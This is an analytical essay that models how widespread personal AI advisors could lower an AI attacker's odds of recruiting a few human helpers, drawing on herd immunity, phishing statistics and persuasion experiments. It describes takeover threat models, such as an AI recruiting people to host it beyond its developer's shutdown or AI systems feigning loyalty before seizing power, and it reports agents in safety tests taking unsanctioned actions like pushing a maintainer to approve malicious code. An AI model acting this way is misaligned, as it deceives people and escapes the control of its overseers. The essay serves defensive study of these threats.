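# Coverage thresholds and herd immunity in defending people against AI manipulation

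## What coverage and herd immunity mean

Herd immunity is the idea, from the study of infectious disease, that enough immune people in a population protect the rest. Whether it applies to manipulation by AI systems matters when an attacker can approach many people but needs only a few. Suppose an AI system needs three people to help carry out a plan and can hold conversations with a million. Some of them have a personal AI advisor, a second AI system that follows their conversations and warns them of manipulation. The attacker will find these people harder to recruit, but that does not necessarily make everyone else safer. Epidemiologists have long had to ask the same question about vaccines, which is how much unvaccinated people gain when their neighbours are vaccinated.

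### Manipulation, helpers and protection

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that changes what a person believes or does by bypassing their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goals, and succeeds only if the reasons survive the listener's scrutiny. They define deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. They treat coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudging, which changes how a choice is presented, as separate categories.

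The line between manipulation and persuasion is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the rival accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. None has won general acceptance. For example, people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though neither is hidden, so defining manipulation as covert influence leaves them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the distinction as contentious in practice. Regulators have had to draw a line anyway. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason so long as it explains the AI system's objectives and how it works.

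Much of this can stay unsettled when counting recruits. A *helper* is anyone who does something the attacker needs, knowingly or not, whether they fell for a lie or accepted money after an honest offer. The definition of manipulation does matter for protection, because an advisor that looks only for manipulation may not warn its user about an honest offer. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful when the change in belief or behaviour works against the target's own interest, which leaves out cases where the helper does well and strangers are harmed. An advisor that looks only to its user's interests could let such an approach through.

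In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built and tested one version of a personal AI advisor. Their "warden" is a language model that reads the conversation between a user and another AI system. After each message from that system, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note. It cannot block anything, and the user can ignore it. In their study with 120 people, an AI with a hidden goal got people to make its intended decision 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it.

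*Coverage*, written c, is the share of people who have this sort of protection. *Efficacy*, written E, is the proportion by which it cuts a person's agreement rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. If an unprotected person who is approached becomes a helper with probability p, a protected person does so with probability p(1 − E). The warden figures correspond to an efficacy of about 0.54 (own arithmetic: 1 − 30.4/65.4), at least for the kinds of decision Wachowiak and colleagues gave their volunteers.

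An efficacy of 0.5 can mean that a protection halves every user's chance of agreeing on each attempt, or that it makes half its users immune and does nothing for the rest. The average agreement rate is the same in both cases if the attacker approaches each person once. If the attacker can try the same person repeatedly, the first kind of protection becomes less effective for everyone, while the second still protects the immune half.

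The *worked example* uses round numbers. The attacker approaches N = 1,000,000 people, and the plan needs k = 3 helpers. An unprotected person agrees with probability p = 1 in 10,000, which is an assumption, not a measurement. If no one is protected, the attacker can expect N × p = 100 helpers, more than thirty times as many as the plan needs.

### Several meanings of one term

A vaccine can protect both the person who gets it and the people around them. According to *How does herd immunity work?*, an explainer from the University of Oxford's Vaccine Knowledge Project, two doses of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fully protect over 99% of recipients against measles. People who never catch measles never pass it on, which helps newborns and others who cannot have the vaccine or do not respond to it.

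"Herd immunity" has several meanings. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011) point out in *Herd Immunity* that some authors use the term for the share of a population that is immune, whatever that share is. Others reserve it for a threshold share above which the number of new cases should fall, and still others use it for a pattern of immunity that should stop a new infection from invading. The term also commonly implies that immune people lower the risk to those near them who are not immune, which Fine and colleagues call *indirect protection* or a herd effect.

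A population can include many immune people without having herd immunity. If 80% of people have some protection, that figure gives the share immune. It doesn't show whether a herd immunity threshold exists, and the other 20% may get no benefit at all.

Indirect protection can be large where it exists. Fine and colleagues cite the conjugate vaccines against pneumococcal and Haemophilus bacteria. In some populations, between one third and two thirds of the total fall in disease occurred in age groups too old to have received the vaccine. This happened because the vaccines also keep the bacteria from living in the nose, so a vaccinated child stops spreading them. A vaccine that prevented illness without reducing infection or infectiousness would have no indirect effect.

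People can be wrong about whether a vaccine protects others as well as its recipients. In *Herd Immunity* (1971), Fox, Elveback and colleagues listed the inactivated polio vaccine among those that do little for others because recipients may still pass the infection on. Fine and colleagues report that several countries have since stopped the spread of wild poliovirus with inactivated vaccines alone.

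### Where the threshold comes from

The derivation starts from the *basic reproduction number*, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. R is the same average at the current level of immunity. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) stresses that R0 depends on how people live and mix as well as on the germ.

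Suppose people mix at random and a randomly chosen share c of them have had a vaccine with efficacy E, the fraction by which it cuts transmission. An infected person then has R0 contacts close enough to pass the infection on.

- R0(1 − c) of those contacts are with unvaccinated people, and all of them lead to infection.
- R0c are with vaccinated people. The vaccine stops a proportion E of these, which leaves R0c(1 − E) infections.

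Adding the two gives the reproduction number at the present coverage:

R = R0(1 − c) + R0c(1 − E) = R0(1 − cE)

If each case leads to R others, then the nth round of infection contains R multiplied by itself n times. That number grows without limit when R is above 1 (until the infection runs short of people) and shrinks towards nothing when R is below 1. The threshold lies at R = 1. Setting R0(1 − cE) equal to 1 and solving for c gives

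c = (1 − 1/R0)/E

Take COVID-19, for which Vegvari and colleagues use an R0 of about 3. With nobody immune, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. A perfect vaccine has to reach 1 − 1/3 of the population, or 67%, because two out of every three contacts then come to nothing and each case replaces only itself. Weaker vaccines have to reach more people, and the requirement climbs quickly (own arithmetic from the formulas above, with R0 = 3):

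| Efficacy E | Coverage needed for R = 1 | R if everyone has the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 133% | 1.5 |

A required coverage of 133% is impossible to reach. Even if everyone received the half-effective vaccine, each case would still lead to 1.5 others on average, and the epidemic would grow. Fine and colleagues state the general rule that vaccinating the whole population cannot eliminate the infection whenever E is below 1 − 1/R0. Only a better vaccine or fewer contacts would help at that point.

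Vaccination indirectly protects unvaccinated people even when coverage is below the herd immunity threshold. Vegvari and colleagues give an equation for the share of a population that an epidemic infects if it runs its whole course. With R0 = 3 and no vaccination, that share is about 94%. If half the population has a perfect vaccine, short of the 67% needed for herd immunity, the epidemic still happens, but it infects only about 58% of the unvaccinated (own arithmetic, applying the same equation to the unvaccinated half). Their risk is more than a third lower than it would be with no vaccination.

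The threshold formula has had critics for about as long as it has existed. Fox and colleagues objected that random mixing holds only in certain small closed groups, such as a boarding school, and pointed to measles epidemics in West African populations where over 90% of people were immune. They argued that there is no absolute answer to what proportion must be immunized to prevent an epidemic, and suggested asking instead what proportion would bring the probability of an epidemic of more than 10 cases below 5%. Their approach transfers rather well to recruitment, where one can ask what coverage brings the probability that an attacker finds its three helpers below some chosen level. This question makes sense whether or not a threshold exists.

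### Tetanus

Everything so far assumes that people catch the infection from each other. Fox and colleagues opened their paper with cases where they don't. The first reason they gave for immunization protecting only the immunized was that the usual source of an infection may not be other people. Their example is tetanus, whose bacterial spores are found in soil, dust and manure and enter the body through a wound.

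*Notes from the Field* (Campbell, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes four American children who developed tetanus in 2024. Childhood tetanus is rare in the United States, at roughly four cases a year, because most children are vaccinated. None of these four had received a dose before the injury, and each spent between 8 and 45 days in hospital. High coverage around them did not protect them, because tetanus does not pass from person to person. Campbell and colleagues conclude that herd immunity is therefore "not a feasible prevention strategy". *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* (Savić, 2025) classes herd immunity as a public good, since it is available to everyone once it exists, but tetanus vaccination as a private good, since it neither stops an infection reaching someone else nor removes bacteria from the soil.

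Let h be the chance that an unvaccinated person gets tetanus in a given year. Among N people with coverage c and efficacy E, the expected number of cases is Nh(1 − cE). This number falls in a straight line as coverage rises, with no point at which the disease collapses, and an unvaccinated person's risk h is the same at 99% coverage as at zero. The threshold formula doesn't apply because a tetanus patient infects nobody. R0 is 0, so R is below 1 before anyone is vaccinated, yet people still get tetanus. An R below 1 means that chains of infection die out, but it doesn't limit the number of cases that come from outside sources.

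Even for measles, indirect protection works by making exposure unlikely. Fine and colleagues note that people whose only protection is the immunity of others "remain fully susceptible to infection, should they ever be exposed". An AI system that contacts a million people one at a time exposes every one of them. This seems more like tetanus, which people get from spores in the soil, than measles, which they catch from each other. An unprotected person gets the same message whether or not their neighbours have advisors.

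The comparison with tetanus is imperfect, though. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, but an attacker's helpers might recruit others. Someone who recognizes a recruitment attempt can also report it or warn others, which could stop the attack before it reaches the next person, whereas vaccinating one person against tetanus does not reduce anyone else's exposure. And a single case of tetanus is a harm in itself, while a plan that needs k = 3 helpers fails with two. We therefore cannot tell from how the first message arrives whether direct contact by an AI system behaves like measles or like tetanus.

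## How coverage changes the odds of finding a few helpers

In the simplest case to analyse, which resembles tetanus, the attacker contacts everyone itself and the people who agree to help recruit nobody else. Protection has no chains of recruitment to break, but coverage can still defeat the plan by leaving the attacker with fewer helpers than it needs. The chance of this depends on how many people the attacker approaches and, when it needs only a few helpers, also depends heavily on luck.

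### From expected helpers to the chance of success

Suppose the attacker approaches N people, a share c of whom have a protection with efficacy E.

- N(1 − c) of them are unprotected and agree with probability p, which gives Np(1 − c) helpers on average.
- Nc of them are protected and agree with probability p(1 − E), which gives Npc(1 − E) more.

The two together come to

expected helpers = Np(1 − cE)

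In the worked example, with perfect protection, the attacker can expect 100 helpers at zero coverage, 10 at 90% and 1 at 99%.

These are averages. An attacker who can expect one helper may find none, or may find three and carry out the plan. The *binomial distribution* gives the probability of each outcome. If n people decide independently and each agrees with probability q, the chance that exactly j of them agree is

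[n!/(j!(n − j)!)] × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

The bracket counts the ways of choosing which j people agree. The rest is the probability that those j agree and everyone else refuses.

At 99% coverage with perfect protection, 10,000 of the million people are unprotected, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to help. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 36.8%. The chance of exactly one helper is also 36.8%, and the chance of exactly two is 18.4%. These add up to 92%, so the attacker finds three or more helpers 8% of the time (own arithmetic).

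When n is large and q is small, the binomial distribution is almost identical to the simpler *Poisson distribution*, which needs only the average number of helpers, written λ. The chance of exactly j helpers is then e^(−λ) × λ^j/j!, where e is about 2.718. An attacker who needs three helpers fails if it finds none, one or two, so

chance of success = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2), with λ = Np(1 − cE)

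N, p, c and E affect the odds only through λ, so a change in one can have the same effect as a change in another. Giving 90% of people a perfect protection is equivalent to giving everyone a protection with efficacy 0.9. An attacker can cancel out either by approaching ten times as many people.

The next table applies the formula to the worked example, and to plans that need one helper or ten (own arithmetic, with perfect protection):

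| Coverage | Expected helpers | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 3 | Success if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 80% | 20 | ~100% | ~100% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 10 | ~100% | 99.7% | 54% |
| 95% | 5 | 99% | 88% | 3% |
| 97% | 3 | 95% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 8% | ~0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% | ~0% |

A programme that protected 90% of the population would look successful by most standards, but it would lower the chance that a plan needing three helpers succeeds by only 0.3 percentage points. Protecting the next 9% would lower that chance by more than 90 points.

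Coverage would still force the attacker to approach more people. If it keeps going until it has three helpers, it needs 3/(p(1 − cE)) approaches on average, which is 30,000 with no protection, 300,000 at 90% coverage and 3 million at 99% (own arithmetic). If each approach costs money or risks exposure, a tenfold increase may matter even when the attacker would eventually succeed.

As with tetanus vaccination, coverage does not protect uncovered people from being persuaded, and they still agree with probability p. But it makes the plan less likely to work, which benefits anyone the plan would have harmed, whether or not they have an advisor.

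### A threshold that the attacker can move

Something that looks like a herd immunity threshold appears if we ask at what coverage the attacker can expect exactly as many helpers as it needs. Setting Np(1 − cE) equal to k and dividing by Np gives 1 − cE = k/(Np), and so

c = (1 − k/(Np))/E

The formula for break-even coverage is the same as the one for the herd immunity threshold, (1 − 1/R0)/E, with Np/k in place of R0. Np/k is how many times over the attacker could staff its plan if nobody had protection. In the worked example it is about 33, so the break-even coverage is 97% if the protection is perfect.

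As with vaccines, if the protection is too weak, even covering everyone won't reach the threshold. This happens when E is below 1 − k/(Np), because the attacker can then expect more helpers than it needs. In the worked example, that means any efficacy below 0.97. If everyone had an advisor that stops 95% of recruitments, the attacker could still expect five helpers and would have an 88% chance of success (own arithmetic).

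The important difference from an epidemic is in who controls the numbers. A virus cannot decide to have a higher R0, but an attacker can raise Np/k by approaching more people. The table shows what this does to the coverage that defenders need (own arithmetic, with p = 1 in 10,000, k = 3 and perfect protection):

| People approached | Expected helpers with no protection | Break-even coverage | Coverage that holds success to 5% |
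|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | none needed | 18% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 70% | 91.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 97% | 99.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.92% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.992% |

In the last column, the attacker must reach no more than about 8,200 unprotected people, whatever the size of the population. If 1 in 10,000 of them would help, the attacker can expect about 0.82 helpers, which gives it a 5% chance of finding three. In a town of 10,000, 8,200 people are most of the residents. In a population of 100 million, they are fewer than one in ten thousand, and it is hard to think of any protective measure that has missed so few.

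Models of phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, also leave these choices to the attacker. In *Many Phish in the C* (2018), the attacker chooses how many messages to send and which kinds of trick to use, and can invent tricks that the organisation's training doesn't cover. The paper concludes that such an attacker can reach a very high total probability of a breach. It also points out that a test with a single phishing message measures resistance to only one kind of trick. Similarly, if p, the agreement rate, is measured with one pitch, it may be far lower than the rate for the pitch an attacker eventually settles on.

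Because the formula multiplies N by 1 − cE, cutting the number of people an attacker can contact by 99% does as much as giving 99% of them perfect protection. Limiting how many strangers one account can message might be easier than giving nearly everyone an advisor, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

### Why needing few helpers blurs the threshold

Reaching the break-even coverage doesn't make anyone safe. At exactly 97% in the worked example, the attacker still succeeds 58% of the time. By contrast, in the standard epidemic model plotted by Fine and colleagues, no unvaccinated people ever catch an infection with an R0 of 3 when coverage is above 67%.

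The difference comes from chance. In a Poisson distribution, the typical spread around the average is the square root of the average. An attacker who can expect 3 helpers will commonly find from 1 to 5, and the odds of finding at least 3 are close to even. An attacker who can expect 3,000 will usually find between 2,945 and 3,055, which is within 2% of the average.

A small plan that needs 3 helpers and can expect 100 with no protection has the same break-even coverage, 97%, as a large plan that needs 3,000 and can expect 100,000. When coverage rises from 96.5% to 97.5%, the small plan's chance of success falls from 68% to 46%. The large plan's chance falls from near certainty to near zero, because the expected number of helpers drops from 3,500 to 2,500. Cutting the small plan's chance of success from 95% to 5% requires raising coverage from 93.7% to 99.2%, whereas the same drop for the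 large plan happens between about 96.9% and 97.1% (own arithmetic).

Researchers who study infectious doses face much the same problem inside a single body. *Transmission and dose–response experiments for social animals* (Conlan, Line and colleagues, 2011) reviews two kinds of model for how the chance of infection depends on the number of germs an animal takes in. In "single-hit" models, one germ can be enough, and each germ independently has probability r of starting an infection. At a dose of D germs, the chance of infection is then 1 − e^(−rD), which is the recruitment formula for k = 1 with germs in place of people. The other models assume that several germs must cooperate, so there is a minimum infective dose, which corresponds to a larger k.

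The steepness of the curve distinguishes the two. Conlan and colleagues show that when the chance of infection is plotted against the logarithm of the dose, the slope of a single-hit curve at its midpoint cannot exceed about 0.8, and that a steeper curve implies cooperation. By the same measure, the recruitment curve has a slope of 0.8 for k = 1, about 1.5 for k = 3 and about 50 for k = 3,000 (own arithmetic). A plan that needs three helpers is therefore much closer to one that needs a single helper than to one with a real threshold.

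Defenders still benefit somewhat when the attacker needs three helpers instead of one. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* describes experiments in which insects received bacterial spores along with varying amounts of toxin. The deaths were too "threshold-like" for single-hit models, meaning that at low doses each extra unit of toxin did more harm than the one before. The attacker's chance of success follows the same pattern when k = 3, with the first expected helper adding 8 percentage points and the second adding 24. Once expected helpers are well below one, halving the number of unprotected people cuts the attacker's chance to almost an eighth, because three unlikely things must all happen, compared with about half when k = 1 (own arithmetic).

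### When one deceived person is enough

Most of the published work on this kind of problem concerns k = 1. An intruder often needs only one employee to make a mistake to get into a company's network. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model the chance that at least one of N recipients falls for a phishing message as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one recipient does. This is the binomial calculation from above with k = 1, since (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody falls for the message.

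Lohn and Jackson report that click rates fell from about 25% to about 3% as education programmes and general digital literacy improved. That is the same reduction as giving everyone a protection with an efficacy of 0.88. Attackers could make up for it by sending more messages, since a 95% chance of at least one click takes 11 messages at the old rate and 99 at the new one (own arithmetic). Lohn and Jackson accept that the lower rate may not keep a dedicated attacker out. They also assume a click rate of 30% for an AI system that writes as well as a human who tailors each message to its target. At that rate, nine messages would be enough for the same 95% chance.

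Older industry data show the same pattern. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report 2013* (2013) used results from a company that runs simulated phishing campaigns. It found that sending three emails gave a better than even chance of at least one click, six gave an 80% chance, and ten made a click almost certain. A click rate of a little under one in four would produce roughly these figures (own arithmetic).

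Verizon cautions that a click does not automatically compromise a system, because the computer must also have a weakness, and the malicious software must install unnoticed and then contact the attacker. The probability of success falls with each step. A helper may likewise have to reply, agree, and then follow through. If each of these happens one time in ten, p is 1 in 1,000, even though one person in ten replied. A study that counts replies, or even promises, will therefore overstate p.

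A low success rate doesn't protect an organisation if the attacker can write to enough people. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined attackers who had taken over one employee's email account and used it to phish others. Attackers used seventeen of these accounts to take over 23 more, with a median of one new account for every 542 fellow employees targeted. At that rate, about 1,600 messages give a 95% chance of at least one success (own arithmetic). The median seems to cover only successful attackers, so the average rate across all attempts was probably lower.

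### A small pool of people with access

The attacker can't keep raising N if only a few people can do what it needs. Suppose that 200 people have the necessary access to a system, that the attacker needs only one of them, and that each agrees with probability 1%. With no protection, the chance that all 200 refuse is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds about 87% of the time.

The table shows what happens if all 200 have an advisor, either with the efficacy of 0.535 that the warden experiment suggests or with a much better one. The last column assumes that the plan needs two of the 200, for example because a second person has to approve any change (own arithmetic, from the binomial distribution):

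| Protection for all 200 people | Each person's chance of agreeing | Success if one helper is enough | Success if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 87% | 60% |
| E = 0.535 | 0.465% | 61% | 24% |
| E = 0.95 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% |

In the worked example, an efficacy of 0.535 was useless even when everyone was covered, because it left more than 46 expected helpers. In a group of 200, the same efficacy and coverage prevent about 30% of the attacker's successes. Complete coverage is also realistic for 200 people, but not for a million. If the protection were perfect, the attacker's chance of success would be just below 5% with five of the 200 uncovered.

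Adding the second person reduces the attacker's chance more when the advisors are good. The reduction is less than a third when nobody has protection and about 95% when E is 0.95. This requires the two people to decide independently. If the second person approves whatever the first one sends, the attacker still needs only one helper.

Open-source software has many small pools of this kind. npm is the main registry for reusable packages of JavaScript code, and its "maintainers" can publish new versions of a package. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) counted 199,327 maintainers in the registry as it stood in 2018. Because packages rely on other packages, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages. According to the study, a compromise of any one of those 391 accounts would be a serious security incident. If each of these maintainers had a 1% chance of being deceived, an attacker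 who tried them all would have a 98% chance of deceiving at least one (own arithmetic).

Such incidents have since happened. In September 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a single developer fell for a phishing email, and attackers then put malicious code into at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The email was part of a larger campaign, so the attackers seem to have relied on emailing many people. In March 2026, an attacker compromised the axios package after gaining access to the lead maintainer's computer. The maintainer's account, relayed in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), describes an elaborate deception aimed at him in particular.

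The axios case suggests that an attacker facing a small pool, who can't find more people with access, can spend far more effort on each of them, which raises p. If effort raised the agreement rate among the 200 from 1% to 10%, an advisor with an efficacy of 0.95 for everyone would leave the attacker with a 63% chance of success rather than 10% (own arithmetic). AI systems make this easier to the extent that they reduce the work of giving each person individual attention. Lohn and Jackson expect that automation could write a handful of high-quality messages for each of many organisations, including ones that would otherwise not have been worth targeting individually.

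An attacker may also not care which organisation it gets into. If ten organisations like the one above each have about a 10% chance of giving way, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and with thirty the chance is 95% (own arithmetic). The pool of possible helpers is small only if the attacker needs particular people, and there can be many substitutes. *Small World with High Risks* found 1,165 packages that reached at least as much of the registry as event-stream, a package that had been attacked.

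Defenders can concentrate on the pool when it is small. The same study simulated a programme that trains and vets the most influential maintainers first, assuming that anyone vetted was safe. The average package relied on code from 40 maintainers. Vetting about 140 people cut the average number of unvetted maintainers to 20, and vetting about 600, or 0.3% of all maintainers, could bring it below 5. For a package with these average numbers, and again with p at 1%, the chance that at least one unvetted maintainer gives in falls from 33% to 18%, and then to under 5% (own arithmetic).

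AI systems have already made approaches like these without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one agent tried to get a project maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer spotted it and rejected it.

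### If the assumptions are false

The calculations assume that people decide independently of one another, but they still hold if some people are more willing to help than others. Conlan and colleagues note that if some germs are more infectious than others, the dose–response curve keeps its shape and only the average infectiousness matters. Similarly, the attacker's odds are the same whether everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing or a few people are much more willing than the rest, as long as the average is the same and each person's chance is small.

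The odds change when one factor affects everyone at once. Suppose the attacker has a single pitch with a 10% chance of being good. A good pitch persuades 1 unprotected person in 1,000 and a bad one persuades nobody, so the average is still 1 in 10,000. An attacker who needs three helpers now succeeds about 10% of the time at any coverage up to 99%. That is far below the 99.7% chance the independent model gives at 90% coverage. At 99.9% coverage, however, the attacker's chance is 0.8%, roughly fifty times what the independent model gives (own arithmetic). The shared factor makes the attacker's chance depend less on coverage, so high coverage provides less safety than the earlier tables suggest.

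Models of infectious disease often allow for this kind of clustering. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* mentions that pathogens often occur in clumps, and that modellers then replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which has a larger variance. Lohn and Jackson justify treating messages as independent in their model by imagining that an AI system writes each one from scratch. They acknowledge that if messages are correlated, each extra message changes the overall probability by less. An attacker that varies its pitches therefore moves closer to the independent case, which helps the attacker at 90% coverage.

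The model also assumes that each person is approached only once. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), about 4% of simulated phishing emails led to a dangerous action, but 25% of the 14,733 employees took at least one such action over 15 months. Approaching the same people repeatedly has much the same effect as increasing N, at least where a protection only lowers the chance that a person agrees to each attempt.

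Coverage also has to be random, meaning that unprotected people are no more willing to help the attacker than anyone else. If the uncovered 1% were five times as likely to agree as the average person, 99% coverage would leave five expected helpers instead of one, and the attacker's chance of finding enough helpers would be 88% instead of 8% (own arithmetic).

Finally, nobody in the model talks to anybody else. It leaves out people who refuse and report the approach, which would help defenders, and people who agree and bring in friends, which would help the attacker. Conlan and colleagues show how much contact like this recruitment can matter in dose experiments on chickens. Researchers housed the birds in groups, so infection could spread between them, and with enough spread a group tended to end up either entirely infected or entirely clear. A model that treated each bird as independent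 gave the wrong infectious dose.

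## How many helpers are needed and how many people would agree

The worked example assumes a plan that needs three helpers and a population in which 1 person in 10,000 would agree to help. Nobody has measured either number for an AI system trying to cause serious harm. The number of helpers needed, k, depends on how much of the work the attacker can do without people. The fraction of people who would agree, p, depends mostly on what the attacker asks them to do and how much it tells them about the purpose.

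### What an AI system would need people for

Writers on AI takeover usually imagine human helpers doing practical jobs. An AI system has no body and can't sign a lease, so it might need people to handle equipment and to rent buildings or servers where its developer can't switch it off. It might also need an employee to grant it access to a system. In most of these accounts, the system needs less help over time, because once it has a secure base it can earn money and run more copies of itself. Such a plan might start with a handful of people, but they would not be interchangeable, since far more people can rent a server than can grant access to a laboratory.

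Seizing a government has always taken many people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the armed forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so even a small coup of this kind has needed about a thousand people.

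Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a very small group or a single person stage a coup without winning over the supporters it once required. Military robots that obey one leader could replace soldiers. The head of an AI company could have its AI workforce build secret loyalties into later systems without any employee knowing. A few people with sole access to the best AI could use it to design weapons or take control of the army's existing robots.

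The few people a plan like this still needs would be hard to recruit. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to plot a coup, so an outside attacker that needed one of them would have very few people to choose from. But it might not have to persuade them to help. Forethought also describes a case in which a leader stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later seize power themselves. Those systems need only one helper (k = 1), who thinks the coup is their own.

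The opposing view is that large projects need many cooperating people and institutions, and that AI doesn't change this as quickly as k = 1 suggests. Someone has to order the robot soldiers, test them and deploy them, while courts and legislatures let it happen. Forethought's own scenarios include engineers who ask for stricter limits and lose the argument, officials who resign, and judges who give way under pressure. The attacker doesn't recruit any of these people, but its plan fails if enough of them hold firm. Sceptics add that people notice strange events and push back, whereas a software flaw stays open until someone fixes it. And as long as power stations, farms and chip factories need human workers, whoever seizes power depends on millions of people turning up for work.

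Forethought accepts that much of this is true today. Its argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts and can do physical work, which it calls far beyond the AI of 2025. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines could do the work and how freely governments would let them. The objection is also weaker against plans to do damage than against plans to govern. Ruling a country requires continuing cooperation, but destroying something may not, so a plan to do damage could have a small k even if a plan to govern has a very large one.

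The number of people recruited can also make a plan look easier than it is. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* describes 31 Iranian plots between 2013 and 2025 that together involved more than 45 Israeli citizens. None led to a successful assassination or targeted attack, although the Israeli authorities say they stopped several at the last minute. Iran recruited these people quickly and with little screening. Israel vets and trains its recruits slowly, and Iranians working for Israel helped smuggle in vehicles that Israel used against Iran's air defences in June 2025.

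If only one recruit in ten can do the job, an attacker that needs three helpers has to recruit about 30 people.

### Knowing and unwitting helpers

Some helpers know what they are part of and others don't. The Iranian cases show that some only suspect it. According to the Washington Institute, the recruits in 25 of the 31 plots knew or at least suspected that they were working for Iran. Some recruiters identified themselves in their first message. Israel Hayom's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Iranian Intelligence* (2025) gives an example that began "Hello, this is Iranian intelligence" and offered money for help.

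The recruits often knew much less about what their work was for. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* mentions a young man who had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another who had to film a hotel lobby. In nearly all cases, the pay was a few hundred dollars at most. The Washington Institute found that many recruits told themselves their work wasn't real espionage.

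An attacker that hides its identity can offer what looks like an ordinary job. Someone asked to deliver a parcel or write software at the going rate has no particular reason to refuse. The agreement rate then resembles the response rate to a job advertisement, which might be 1 in 100 among people in general and far higher among people looking for work. These figures are guesses, but they are at least a hundred times the rate in the worked example.

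A personal AI advisor may be of little use here. If a job offer states the task and the pay correctly and its only fault is an unstated purpose, it may contain no manipulation for the advisor to detect. If the advisor's efficacy against such offers is zero, the attacker can expect the same number of helpers at any level of coverage.

Coverage can still stop a plan that has at least one step nobody could mistake for ordinary work. The relevant k is then the number of people needed for the job that fewest would accept. Suppose a plan needs 20 people for harmless-looking jobs, which 1 person in 100 would accept, and two people for a plainly criminal job, which 1 in 100,000 would accept. Among a million people, the attacker can expect 10,000 who would accept the first kind of job and 10 who would accept the second, so it will almost certainly find enough of both. If 90% of people have an advisor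 that misses every harmless-looking job but always stops the criminal request, the attacker can still fill the 20 jobs many times over. But it can expect only one person to accept the criminal job, and its chance of finding the two it needs falls to 26% (own arithmetic).

### What persuasion experiments measure

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure changes of opinion. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports experiments in which more than 76,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved them about 14 points further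 than a chat about a neutral subject did. Champion debaters and professional charity canvassers each moved them about 6 points less than the AI did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

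In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to a persuasive AI, to a canvasser from a fundraising firm, or to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the persuasive AI by about 21p.

The important figure for a recruiter is how many people say yes at all, and the AI's lead was smaller on that measure. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Much of the remaining difference came from donors giving more.

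None of these figures can be used as an estimate of p. Giving part of an unexpected pound to a well-known charity is legal, costs almost nothing and makes most people feel good, whereas helping with a serious crime risks prison and goes against most people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues call their donation low-stakes and say that results may differ when the stakes are higher. Their participants had also signed up for paid conversations, which lasted 10 to 14 minutes on average, but someone who gets an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it.

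The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the donors received a second £1 about four and a half months after the first, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave. An attacker whose plan takes months would have to keep persuading its helpers, and each new conversation would give them another chance to back out or tell someone.

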